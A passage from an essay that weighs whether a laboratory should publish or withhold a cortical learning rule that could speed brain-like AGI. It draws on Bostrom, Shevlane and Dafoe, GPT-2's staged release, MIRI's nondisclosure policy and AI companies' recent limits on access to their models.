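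His estimate comes to about $1.40 per neuron, roughly a seventieth of the zebrafish cost, and nobody has yet mapped a mammal's brain for close to that price. At the same rate, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least two thousand times the storage needed for a mouse brain.

A wiring map alone would not be enough to emulate a brain. Schons says an emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, hormones and non-neuronal cells, accurate neural activity, and changes in the wiring, and that no existing model has them all. The most complete simultaneous recordings with single-cell resolution cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's nervous system. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse by 2028, and Schons expects a human emulation in the next few decades. Byrnes once hoped for a human wiring map in the 2030s but now suggests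 2040, or 2050 and later if money is short.

These dates are late compared with the pace of AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a forum memo, argues that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work and that the safety case for them is weak. It roughly estimates that investing $100 million would reduce risk by about three chances in a million, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. Most of that reduction depends on AI development halting worldwide until emulation is ready. The estimate rests on guesses, but Schons, who took up emulation hoping to give AI human values, has also come to doubt his plan because AI is developing so quickly. A funder worried about AGI therefore has little reason to pay for a complete human emulation now, though partial emulations could still arrive in time to matter.

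### Can a funder steer this finely?

The three advances behind Schons's estimate work on any brain tissue, so a funder who pays for better tracing software to map the hypothalamus will also make it cheaper for Flourish to map the cortex.

A tool can still help one field more than another if one field has more left to learn. Suppose, with invented dates, that researchers are on course to understand the cortex in 2040 and the steering subsystem in 2060. A new tool lets them understand the cortex one year sooner and the steering subsystem ten years sooner, so the gap shrinks from 20 years to 11. But they would still understand the cortex first, which is the wrong order, and everyone working on other approaches to alignment would lose a year. Byrnes would accept this trade because he thinks the loss is small and the knowledge would be valuable.

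Benson-Tilsen said that cutting a 30-year pause in AI development to 28 years was not worth an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment, though he admitted that these numbers might be a caricature. He also doubts that funders can tell good trades from bad ones, since many people have promised a lot of safety for a little acceleration and delivered a little safety for a lot of acceleration. He compares such offers to used cars, where there is probably a bargain but a buyer who cannot recognise it should shop elsewhere. Byrnes thinks a bad record justifies suspicion, but that people should still examine the particular proposal.

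Almost everyone Byrnes can think of who is trying to develop a more powerful successor to language models describes the work in terms that sound like safety, such as "robustness" or "controllability", and most of them mean it. A funder who announces a programme on safe brain research will therefore attract sincere proposals to study the cortex, so reviewers would have to ask whether an AGI developer would need each proposal's result anyway.

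Funders can steer research most effectively when the work is specific to a brain region. Someone has to choose which tissue to image first, and those choices have favoured regions involved in learning. In 2023 a team from Harvard and Google began a project to map ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, between 2% and 3% of the whole, around the hippocampus, which is central to memory. A funder could pay to map the same volume around the hypothalamus. The human hypothalamus weighs about four grams, so mapping it would cost a tiny fraction of what it would cost to map a whole human brain.

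The work after the map is even easier to direct. Labelling neuropeptides and their receptors in the hypothalamus, then testing one cell group after another in living animals, would add little to the understanding of cortical learning. Governments may be willing to fund some of this. Byrnes says that he contributed to an essay on brain mapping for AI alignment by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and that a White House document on research priorities cited it. A programme that funds only a whole-brain map would give up its influence over how the map is used.

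## Weighing publication against withholding

Funders can steer only unfinished research. The university laboratory with the layer 5 learning rule already has an equation, a small working network and a draft paper, so its members now have to weigh the benefits to people of publishing against those of withholding.

### What publication offers

Medicine is a common reason for studying the cortex, and research into how the cortex learns has already changed at least one treatment. A baby born with a dense cataract in one eye sees almost nothing with that eye. Doctors once saw little point in removing such a cataract, because the eye usually stayed nearly blind even after a successful operation. Hubel and Wiesel, whose work also inspired the convolutional network, found out why. In 1963 they described kittens that had one eye stitched shut for the first two or three months of life. When they reopened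 the eye, nearly all cells in the visual cortex responded only to the other one. Closing an adult cat's eye for as long had no such effect.

Experience during a short early period therefore determines which eye the cortical cells respond to. Surgeons now try to remove a dense cataract in one eye within about the first six weeks of life, and parents then cover the good eye for part of each day so that the cortex learns to use the other. In 1998 Takao Hensch and colleagues linked the timing of this period to inhibition. Mice that could not release enough GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, did not go through the period until the researchers gave them diazepam, a drug that strengthens GABA's effect. A correct learning rule might help doctors reopen the period in adults with a lazy eye, or do something similar for stroke patients relearning to speak.

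This history is a good argument for publishing research on cortical learning, but a weaker one for publishing a complete learning rule. The surgeons needed to know when the cortex learns, and they have managed for sixty years without an equation for how it learns. Delaying the equation by a year would probably harm fewer patients than delaying an ordinary clinical finding by a year.

Publication also exposes mistakes. In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported that 70 research teams had tested the same nine hypotheses on the same brain scans. No two teams analysed the data in quite the same way, and they reached different answers on several hypotheses. A laboratory that works alone on its own recordings makes one such set of choices and never sees the choices other teams would make. But correction can help or harm safety. Outsiders may show that a frightening result is wrong, or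 they may find the small error that stopped a nearly correct rule from working.

Withholding can also harm researchers' careers. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), notes that AI researchers prefer to work where they can publish, because papers build their reputation with peers and future employers. He expects this motive to be strongest among the most talented young researchers, who gain the most from showing their ability. The same is true in neuroscience. If the laboratory withholds its rule, the professor loses one paper out of perhaps two hundred, while the doctoral student who spent five years on the recordings may lose the chance of an academic job. A laboratory known for withholding would also find it hard to recruit, and its best applicants might go to companies that pay more and care less about the problem.

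Openness also gives governments and the public some warning. Bostrom thinks outsiders could plan better, and governments could judge when to step in, if they knew what AI systems can do and what their developers intend. But he points out that this requires openness about capabilities and plans, not necessarily about code or technical detail. For example, a regulator could know that someone has a learning rule that needs a tenth of the usual data without knowing how the rule works.

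Safety researchers need more detail than regulators. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* supports Byrnes's view that some of the most relevant insights for alignment will come from neuroscience, especially work on how the steering subsystem teaches the learning subsystem. This is a direct reason to publish work on the hypothalamus, but only an indirect reason to publish a rule for layer 5. Bostrom argues more generally for giving outsiders access. People can deceive themselves more easily about how safe their AI is than about how capable it is, because capability tests give clear feedback, so outside critics may improve safety work more than other work.

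Benson-Tilsen is more pessimistic about both publishing and withholding. In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he writes that safety researchers who publicly discussed the components of AGI sped up the AI industry without solving alignment, and that those who avoided such discussion did not solve it either. He thinks alignment is too hard for an isolated person or small group. If he is right, a laboratory that keeps its rule secret cannot expect to work out alone how to use it safely.

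### What withholding offers and what it costs

The main benefit of withholding is time for alignment work. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes prioritizes designing reward functions and working out how human social instincts operate. If fifty people worldwide were working on those two problems, a month's delay would give them about four extra person-years. That is a useful amount for so small a field, though it would help little if the problem takes decades.

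Delay would also slow safety research if safety researchers depended on the withheld paper. Bostrom gives a reason to expect them to lose less than others. Safety researchers already tend to share their work, so they gain less when the rest of AI becomes more open, and openness speeds up capability research more than safety research. Extra time also allows slower improvements outside the laboratory, such as better institutions and agreements between countries. None of this happens automatically, and a delay achieves very little if nobody works on reward functions during it.

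Withholding the rule would lose all the benefits of publication, and it might not keep the rule from being used. If the laboratory keeps quiet and Flourish discovers the same rule two years later, the public would know nothing about the most important result in the field, and Flourish alone would decide what to build with it. According to SiliconANGLE, Flourish is reportedly already in talks with a chipmaker about a processor that could run its model. Meta bought Flourish co-founder Thomas Reardon's previous start-up, CTRL-Labs, in 2019 and built a wristband on its technology. A discovery made at a small neuroscience company could similarly end up with one of the largest AI developers without ever appearing in a journal.

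People worried about such concentration long before Flourish existed. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) writes that many are justifiably afraid of leaving the power to create AGI and determine its values in the hands of a few. She adds that people who work on AI safety disagree about how open the field should be.

Publishing the rule would still leave Flourish with an advantage over everyone else, because a company can read every public paper and publish nothing in return. Benson-Tilsen expects Flourish to quickly adopt any cheaper way of finding out how the brain works. So a university that publishes the rule to prevent a private monopoly may instead save Flourish two years of work.

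### Would the careful or the careless gain more?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, provide a way to judge whether a publication would help people who might cause harm (attackers) more than people who might prevent it (defenders). For both groups, they consider how likely people are to obtain the knowledge anyway and whether they could understand and apply it. For defenders, they also consider how many more people would work on a solution, whether a good solution is possible, and how hard it would be to spread.

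The answers vary widely between fields. Publishing a software flaw often helps the defenders, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks and distribute it online. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys and replace the locks by hand, and angry locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publication favors attackers even more in nuclear engineering, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

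Shevlane and Dafoe were concerned with deliberate misuse, whereas the main danger of a cortical learning rule comes from well-meaning developers. In an appendix, they suggest that their framework could also cover accidents if "attackers" included people who use the technology negligently or put other goals ahead of safety. For a learning rule, the defenders would be alignment researchers and careful developers. The table applies the factors to the layer 5 rule.

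| Factor | The layer 5 rule | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Could careless developers find it themselves? | A few well-funded companies could; most developers could not | Withholding |
| Could they apply it? | Yes, easily, if the code is public and runs on one graphics card | Withholding |
| Is it enough on its own? | No, they still need an architecture, data and a reward function | Publishing |
| Would more people work on a solution? | Probably some, once they knew what to prepare for | Publishing |
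| Does a good solution exist? | Nobody can yet write a reward function for kindness | Withholding |
| Could a solution spread? | Only slowly, once thousands of people have their own copies | Withholding |
| Does the rule itself help defenders? | Disputed | Unclear |

Counting rows proves little, since one factor, possibly the disputed one, may outweigh all the others. Byrnes thought that even a complete simulator of the neocortex would not make it much easier to find a reliable method of control. If he is right, the rule resembles the centrifuge blueprint. Bostrom, however, considers the possibility that a method of control would depend on the details of the system, in which case safety researchers would need those details early. Benson-Tilsen opposes the research, but his claim that nobody can predict a mind's values without understanding its intelligence has the same implication. For this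 paper, Byrnes seems closer to the truth, because an equation for how synapses keep old memories gives a safety researcher little idea of what values a machine would develop.

A paper has its greatest effect on people who could apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone", and they place it differently for each part of a publication. A scientific insight matters most to strong groups that had almost reached it. Code is most useful to weaker groups, because a strong group could rewrite it from the paper. A trained network is most useful to people who cannot afford to train one. For the layer 5 rule, an AI company with its own neuroscientists would be near the top of the zone, and thousands of students and small start-ups would be well inside it. AI research agents move both ends of the zone, because they help people apply a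 paper's findings and also help people discover those findings without the paper.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would do more to increase misuse than to prevent it, and that this would happen more often than in computer security. They reason from examples and offer no measurements. They also leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and the general advance of science, so they would not count the cataract operation. They say that such benefits could outweigh a bad result.

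Shevlane and Dafoe's most challenging advice is to disregard the chance that another group will soon publish the same thing, which researchers often use to excuse a risky paper. They think researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose five laboratories are each within a year of the rule. Each can truthfully claim that withholding its own paper would achieve little, so all five publish. If all five had withheld, the rule might have stayed unknown for five years. The advice suits a funder or a journal, whose policy covers many laboratories, better than it suits a lone author. An author who withholds while the other four laboratories publish gives up a paper for a delay of a few months, so the time until rediscovery is still the right number for that author to use.

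### Speed and the leader's margin

Bostrom considers how openness affects competition among AI developers. He is interested in both alignment, which he calls the control problem, and how to ensure that whoever controls very advanced AI uses it for the common good.

He thinks greater openness would probably speed up AI development, at least when a developer chooses it freely. He sees this as a benefit in the near future, because useful technology would arrive sooner. In the long run, faster development leaves less time to solve the control problem. He expects the effect on speed to be modest, and for the great majority of neuroscience papers it must be close to zero. The paper on the layer 5 rule could be an exception, and in its case the effect on speed favours withholding.

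Bostrom is more concerned about the gap between the leading developer and the rest. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the leader. He imagines a method of control that takes six months to build and test after everything else in the AI works. A developer with a year's lead could add it and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead would have to choose between safety and winning. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Publishing the layer 5 rule would narrow the lead by more than Bostrom's general argument implies, because a rule that needs less data and computing power would also reduce the two advantages he expects to remain.

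Secrecy gives a lead only to a developer that has the secret, though. If the university laboratory withholds its rule, the existing leads among AI developers stay as they were. If Flourish alone finds the rule, it gains a lead, but whether that makes anyone safer depends on whether a company with $500 million of investors' money would use the lead to pause for six months. Bostrom's argument is therefore a good reason for secrecy when the leader is careful, but a much weaker one when the leader is in a hurry.

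Publication's effect on the concentration of power is harder to predict. Sharing algorithms makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI, and preventing such a monopoly was one of the original reasons for founding OpenAI. But Bostrom also describes a case in which openness helps a small group. If everyone shares the same ideas and only one insight is missing, whoever finds it can reach AGI first, even with few resources. This could happen in neuroscience if universities published most of the cortical algorithm and a private company kept the last part secret.

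Bostrom argues that openness does little harm while dangerous AI is still far off, since the information would have spread by the final stage anyway. That is still a good argument for releasing a wiring map that may take fifteen years to interpret, but it is now a weaker one for releasing a working rule, because AI has advanced so far since 2017 that nobody can be confident the final stage is distant. The exchange of ideas has also become less equal. Bostrom described leading companies that regularly presented their latest work at conferences, but in 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size or how it had trained it, so an author who publishes today is helping companies that may share nothing in return.

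### How many months would one paper save?

A rough calculation can show whether a paper deserves this much worry. The expected number of months by which it would bring AGI forward is

M = R × U × T × B

R is the chance that the result is right, and U is the chance that AI developers use it if it is right. T is the number of months until somebody else would have found the result, and B is the chance that AI based on the brain reaches AGI before other kinds. The figures below are illustrative, and no one has measured them.

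An interesting but untested idea might have a 10% chance of being right and a 50% chance of being used, with a rival 12 months behind and a 20% chance that the brain-based route reaches AGI first. Multiplying these gives 0.12 months, or less than four days. A rule that already works in a small network and depends on recordings nobody else has might have a 50% chance of being right and an 80% chance of being used, with a rival 36 months behind and a 50% chance that the brain-based route reaches AGI first. That gives 7.2 months, sixty times as much.

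The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the answer. The input with the widest range of plausible values therefore matters most. The next table starts from the untested idea and raises one input at a time.

| Change to the first example | Months |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| Chance of use rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.19 |
| Chance that the brain route wins rises from 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.30 |
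| Time to rediscovery rises from 12 to 36 months | 0.36 |
| Chance of being right rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.60 |
| All four | 7.2 |

In this case, the chance of being right makes the biggest difference. This is awkward for a cautious laboratory, because the experiments that would show whether its rule works would also make the rule dangerous to publish. In other cases, the time to rediscovery could matter more, because a probability cannot exceed 1 but a discovery can go unnoticed for a decade, as Werbos's version of backpropagation did.

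### What the calculation leaves out

An average can hide a small chance of a large effect. In the first example, the average of 0.12 months comes from a 1% chance of bringing AGI forward by a year and a 99% chance of no effect. In the second, there is a 20% chance of losing three years. If alignment researchers could cope with losing a month but not with losing three years, the average understates the danger.

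The formula also assumes that saving 36 months on one discovery brings AGI forward by 36 months, which is true only if everything else is ready. If developers need four other discoveries that will take just as long, publishing this one saves no time, so the formula's answer is too high. B can also make the answer too low, because a continual-learning rule might be just as useful to the makers of language models, and the formula gives no weight to that case. An author with such a rule should replace B with the chance that whichever approach wins will use it.

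Small effects can add up, too. If a hundred laboratories each publish a paper worth 0.12 months, and the papers don't duplicate one another, together they bring AGI forward by a year. None of the laboratories would have found anything to worry about in its own paper, which is another reason for a funder to consider the whole field. The formula also leaves out the leader's margin, because it gives the same answer whether one careful company receives the rule or everyone does.

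Above all, the number of months by which a paper brings AGI forward doesn't measure its harm. About 60 million people die each year, or 5 million a month. If AGI halved the death rate, getting it a month sooner would postpone about 2.5 million deaths, or about 0.03% of everyone alive. Someone who cares only about people living now should then welcome the earlier date unless each month gained adds more than about 0.03 percentage points to the risk that AGI kills everyone. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would accept far less extra risk, because extinction would prevent all of them from living. Bostrom draws the same distinction without these numbers, finding that faster AI looks good for people alive today and that its value is uncertain for anyone who counts the future equally. Two authors can therefore agree on every input and on the resulting 7.2 months, but still disagree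 about whether to publish.

### Why authors may misjudge their own work

Authors tend to be too confident in their findings. In 2013 Katherine Button and colleagues estimated that the typical neuroscience study had only about a 21% chance of detecting a real effect. When studies are that weak, a larger share of the positive findings are false, and their authors are badly placed to tell which. An author who puts R at 0.8 because the result was statistically significant should probably halve it.

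The chance that AI developers will use a finding is hard to estimate because few neuroscientists know what developers need. Even developers can be wrong about which part of their own work others will want, as the designers of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model were.

Pride leads authors to think nobody else would have found their result for years, while fear of a rival leads them to think somebody will publish it next month. The second belief is also convenient, because it lowers their estimate of T and so justifies publishing at once. As for B, people who have spent their careers on brain-inspired AI usually chose it because they thought it would work, so they are likely to rate its chances higher than other researchers would.

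These errors do not reliably cancel out, and experience won't correct them, because an author will probably never learn whether a paper brought AGI closer, or by how much.

The laboratory's own documents can provide a check. Researchers may promise in a grant application that their work will transform artificial intelligence, and describe its effect on AI as negligible in a risk assessment. Both documents contain estimates of U and B, so a reviewer of the decision can ask the researchers which they believe. Separate estimates from a competitor in the same field and from an AI engineer with no stake in the paper also help. If their answers range from four days to seven months, the average is of little use, and the reviewer should find out which input they disagree about.

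## Choosing how much to release, when and to whom

The laboratory with the layer 5 rule has options between posting everything and staying silent. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, separate the decisions about what to release, when, and to whom. They point out that AI researchers already make these decisions, often for practical or commercial reasons, and that few always publish everything others would need to run their systems.

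### Leaving out the method or the code

Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, ranks what a laboratory could release, from least to most: a bare idea, pseudocode (a program's steps written for people to read), a detailed paper, trained models, source code and a finished product. The less a laboratory releases, the more skill an imitator needs. One of his examples is Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players. Its makers published only the pseudocode, to avoid harming the poker community and online poker companies.

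Withholding the code for AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, delayed other people's access to comparable software by about four months. Google DeepMind described the model in *Nature* in May 2024, with pseudocode but no code. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter complaining that they could not properly check the work or build on it. By September a start-up, Chai Discovery, had released a model of similar accuracy, and DeepMind released its own code to academics in November. The layer 5 equation is far simpler than AlphaFold 3, and an AI agent could probably turn it into code in a day.

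Leaving out the equation as well would protect much more. Government advisers hoped for this kind of protection when they asked two laboratories to cut the methods from papers on H5N1 bird flu. But referees cannot check an equation they have not seen, and most journals want enough detail for others to repeat the work. A wrong equation could go uncorrected for years. The laboratory would know the protection had failed if another group published the equation, or released software that behaved as if it used a similar one.

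### What an announcement gives away

Competitors can learn from a paper that there is something to find, even if the paper contains no equation. Suppose a company thinks it has a 10% chance of finding a cortical rule that works in artificial networks. The search would cost $5 million and success would be worth $30 million, so the expected return is $3 million, less than the cost, and the company does not start. Then a laboratory announces that it has such a rule. If the company now puts its chance at 80%, the expected return is $24 million and the search is worth paying for.

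Details in an abstract can shorten the search for a mechanism. If twenty mechanisms seemed plausible before, perhaps four remain after the abstract mentions layer 5 and one kind of synapse. Hagendorff uses Bostrom's term "idea hazard" for the danger that an idea alone is enough for someone else to carry it out.

Something like this may have happened with reasoning models. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that results kept improving with more training and more thinking time, but it didn't disclose the training method or show the model's full reasoning. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, and described its training method. DeepSeek had already been working on reinforcement learning, so nobody outside the company knows how much time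 the announcement saved it. But every competitor learned from the announcement that the approach was worth the computing power.

Suddenly stopping publication can also reveal that research has become sensitive. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. A laboratory known for its papers on layer 5 of the cortex should keep publishing the harmless ones, so that it is less obvious when it withholds others.

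### Delay

A delay does less harm than permanent secrecy, and computer security researchers already use delays. When they find a flaw, they commonly give the software's maker about 90 days to fix it before telling everyone else. The delay works because the maker gets the details on the first day.

Nobody can patch a learning rule, so the layer 5 laboratory would have to decide what the delay is for. It could ask a safety group to test whether a network that never forgets also keeps unwanted behavior that its developers try to train out. If nobody has run that test by the review date, the delay has failed, and extending it would probably achieve no more. The delay also fails if a competitor posts the same rule first, and the doctoral student would then lose the credit.

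### GPT-2 and staged release

In a staged release, a developer publishes part of its work and watches what happens before deciding about the next part. OpenAI made the method well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that OpenAI feared people would use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media.

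In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and released the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. The gaps gave its staff time to study each version before releasing a larger one, and the public time to get used to convincing machine-written text.

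OpenAI monitored forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and these discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the first announcement had prompted the discussions. Researchers at Cornell University showed people the best of the news stories GPT-2 generated. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two largest versions about 75% of the time, similar to real *New York Times* articles. The last increase in size therefore gave a forger little extra help. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time.

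Many prominent researchers criticised the decision. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. Hagendorff doubts that the monitoring was reliable, because watching online communities would miss private plans, later misuse and the most capable attackers. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not rule out misuse by governments.

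Students also copied the model. Connor Leahy in Munich rebuilt it and intended to publish, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Partly to show that it could be done, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University released their copy in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the full model. By November OpenAI accepted that it could no longer rely on secrecy, since it had already described the method. It had also been largely unable to find out how far other groups had got with their copies.

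OpenAI found little misuse, but that could be because it was careful or because GPT-2 was too weak to be of much use to criminals. The case shows that staging can produce evidence, such as the Cornell results, before the final release. But OpenAI could start with a smaller, weaker model, whereas an equation has no weaker version, since it is the same for a network of a thousand connections or a trillion. The layer 5 laboratory could release the finding first, then the equation, then the code, but most of the danger would come with the equation.

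### Sharing with a few people

OpenAI also gave outside researchers access to the larger versions before releasing them to the public. It published a summary of its standard agreement, which a neuroscience laboratory could adapt. Partners could not pass the model on or use it commercially, and they had to report on their work every four weeks. They also had to submit any paper to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block it only on safety grounds. Partners' liability was unlimited, a term many university lawyers would refuse.

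A laboratory that chooses its own partners is likely to favor its friends. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access to an AI model. Outside auditors could then report unflattering results without worrying that the developer would end their access.

Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. In February 2023 Meta began sending its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it on a public forum. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service and planned to release the trained parameters later, but they leaked after 12 days. Those leaks were obvious because large files appeared online. A leaked equation would be harder to notice, because it fits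 in a text message and a recipient can remember it. The laboratory might learn of the leak only when some company's models began to learn continually.

Telling only safety researchers keeps the group smaller and gives the people who might prevent harm a head start, but they cannot publish any work that builds on the secret. Many of the best-qualified researchers work for AI companies, so the agreement would have to stop them from telling colleagues who train the models. The plan also fails, though less visibly, if the recipients have no use for the rule, which is quite likely in this case. The laboratory should ask them after six months what they have learned, and should not tell anyone else if they have learned nothing.

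### An institute that kept its research private

*2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018) announced a much broader kind of secrecy at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on alignment. MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so most results would stay inside the institute unless somebody decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

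MIRI's main difficulty was that it could not predict which ideas about safe AI would also help people build more powerful AI. It illustrated this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for each answer, so users know how large the error could be, but it makes no computation faster. A safety idea like this would be harmless to publish. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers discovered modern machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. It can take years to find out which kind of idea one has.

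The policy was also meant to help researchers think more freely. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided some ideas because they had not yet checked whether these were dangerous, and that they thought more freely in meetings that everyone knew were confidential. The policy let them explore an idea before worrying about whether to publish it. MIRI also thought most of its ideas were still too confused to be useful to outsiders.

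MIRI expected this policy to make recruitment and fundraising harder and to bring it less useful criticism from outsiders. It also recognised that a late release leaves others less time to build on the work. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction the outlet had seen to worries about openness.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the research MIRI had been most excited about had "largely failed". Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or mistakes in the theory. He did not mention secrecy as a cause. According to the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI's top priority is now public communication and policy change, because it has become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time.

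Outsiders can learn little from a failure they cannot inspect. MIRI may have withheld nothing dangerous, or an outside critic might have found the flaw in 2018. In a forum discussion of *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader complained that donors could not judge the organisation without a list of its outputs and costs. An employee replied that secrecy was not the main reason for the lack of detail, and that MIRI wants the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one exhaustively. A neuroscience laboratory has an advantage over MIRI because an experiment can show that the laboratory's rule is wrong even if nobody outside knows about it.

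### Sealed records

A scientist can keep a result secret and still prove later that they had it first. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed envelopes for this purpose for centuries. In February 1940 Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, sent one from the front. He killed himself that June as German troops approached, and the envelope stayed sealed until 2000. Mathematicians then found that he had anticipated part of the calculus of random processes that Kiyosi Itô developed during the war. Some now call the best-known result of that calculus the Itô–Doeblin formula.

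A laboratory can do the same today with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the text, but changing even one comma produces a different string. If the laboratory publishes the string now and the manuscript in three years, anyone can check that the text has not changed. The laboratory should first add random characters to the file, especially if it contains only a short equation, so that a competitor cannot test guesses against the string.

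This costs almost nothing and keeps the finding secret, but it doesn't help patients or other scientists. It would also do little for the student, because hiring committees count papers. A dishonest laboratory could seal twenty equations and open only the one that turned out to be right, so whoever keeps the records should disclose how many each laboratory has made. The record has failed if a rival publishes the rule and other scientists ignore the earlier claim.

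### Stopping the project

Stopping a line of research works best before it has produced a result. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria. The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of natural ones, and the bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells.

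The layer 5 laboratory already has its equation, so stopping could only prevent the next step, such as testing the rule in a large network. Stopping may still be worthwhile, because a successful test would show everyone how valuable the rule is. But the laboratory would lose the chance to find out whether the rule fails at scale, in which case it would be safe to publish. Its researchers would also need new jobs. If an AI company hired them and soon began work on continual learning, stopping the project would have moved the research to a place with less reason to be careful.

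### What the leading AI companies do now

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers and required several approvals before publication. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarises that report, attributes the change to competition. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that researchers said DeepMind had held back work that made Google's own models look weaker. One researcher quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today. According to Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind responded that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that the rules spare researchers wasted effort.

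In 2026 companies began to restrict their best models too. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations so they could fix their systems first. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #162* that the model's existence had already leaked, as had the source code of another Anthropic product. Summarising a Bloomberg article, iPress adds in *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики* that Mythos was expensive to run and that limiting access made the model harder for Chinese companies to copy. In June, Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, the US government was approving OpenAI's early customers for GPT-5.6 one by one. By October Google had limited its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to selected cybersecurity workers. Xataka objects in *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026)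 that the only test results came from Google and that few outsiders could check them.

Outside evaluators do not fully solve this problem. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI want a say in what evaluators publish, to protect trade secrets. OpenAI removed non-public data from a report on the Hugging Face break-in and changed the report's structure and tone, although the researchers said their main conclusions stayed the same. Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found the most advanced models to be the least transparent.

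In November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about whether to keep future models entirely in-house, according to an Axios report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures on the company's progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Releasing these figures comes close to the openness about capabilities that Bostrom recommended.

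A university can copy only part of this. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor customers and cut them off, but a professor who has emailed an equation to ten people cannot take it back. It is also hard to tell whether a company is withholding a model out of caution or commercial interest. A laboratory that withholds its rule for safety should therefore put its reasons in writing, set a date to reconsider, and not license the rule in the meantime, because licensing would release it to those who can pay and withhold it from everyone else.

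### Theses, talks and funders' rules

Much of a result may be public before anyone discusses withholding it. Researchers submit conference abstracts months before the meeting, and people photograph posters. A server such as bioRxiv lets authors mark a preprint as withdrawn but normally keeps the original online. Journals send manuscripts to two or three referees, who promise confidentiality but are often the authors' closest competitors. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) publishes summaries of the projects it funds, which may already have revealed the idea.

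A doctoral thesis is harder to hold back because the student needs it to graduate. Many universities will keep a thesis private for a year or two, but the examiners still read it, and in some countries the student must defend it in public. A supervisor who sees the problem early could give the student a second project that can be published even if the first is withheld.

Funders often require researchers to share data too. Since January 2023, NIH has asked applicants whose research will generate scientific data to submit a plan for managing and sharing them. It expects researchers to share the data when they publish the associated paper or when the award ends, whichever comes first. The policy covers the data needed to validate and replicate findings, even if no paper ever uses them, but excludes laboratory notebooks and preliminary analyses. A laboratory can therefore usually keep an unpublished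 equation to itself, but it usually has to share the measurements from which someone else could work out the equation.

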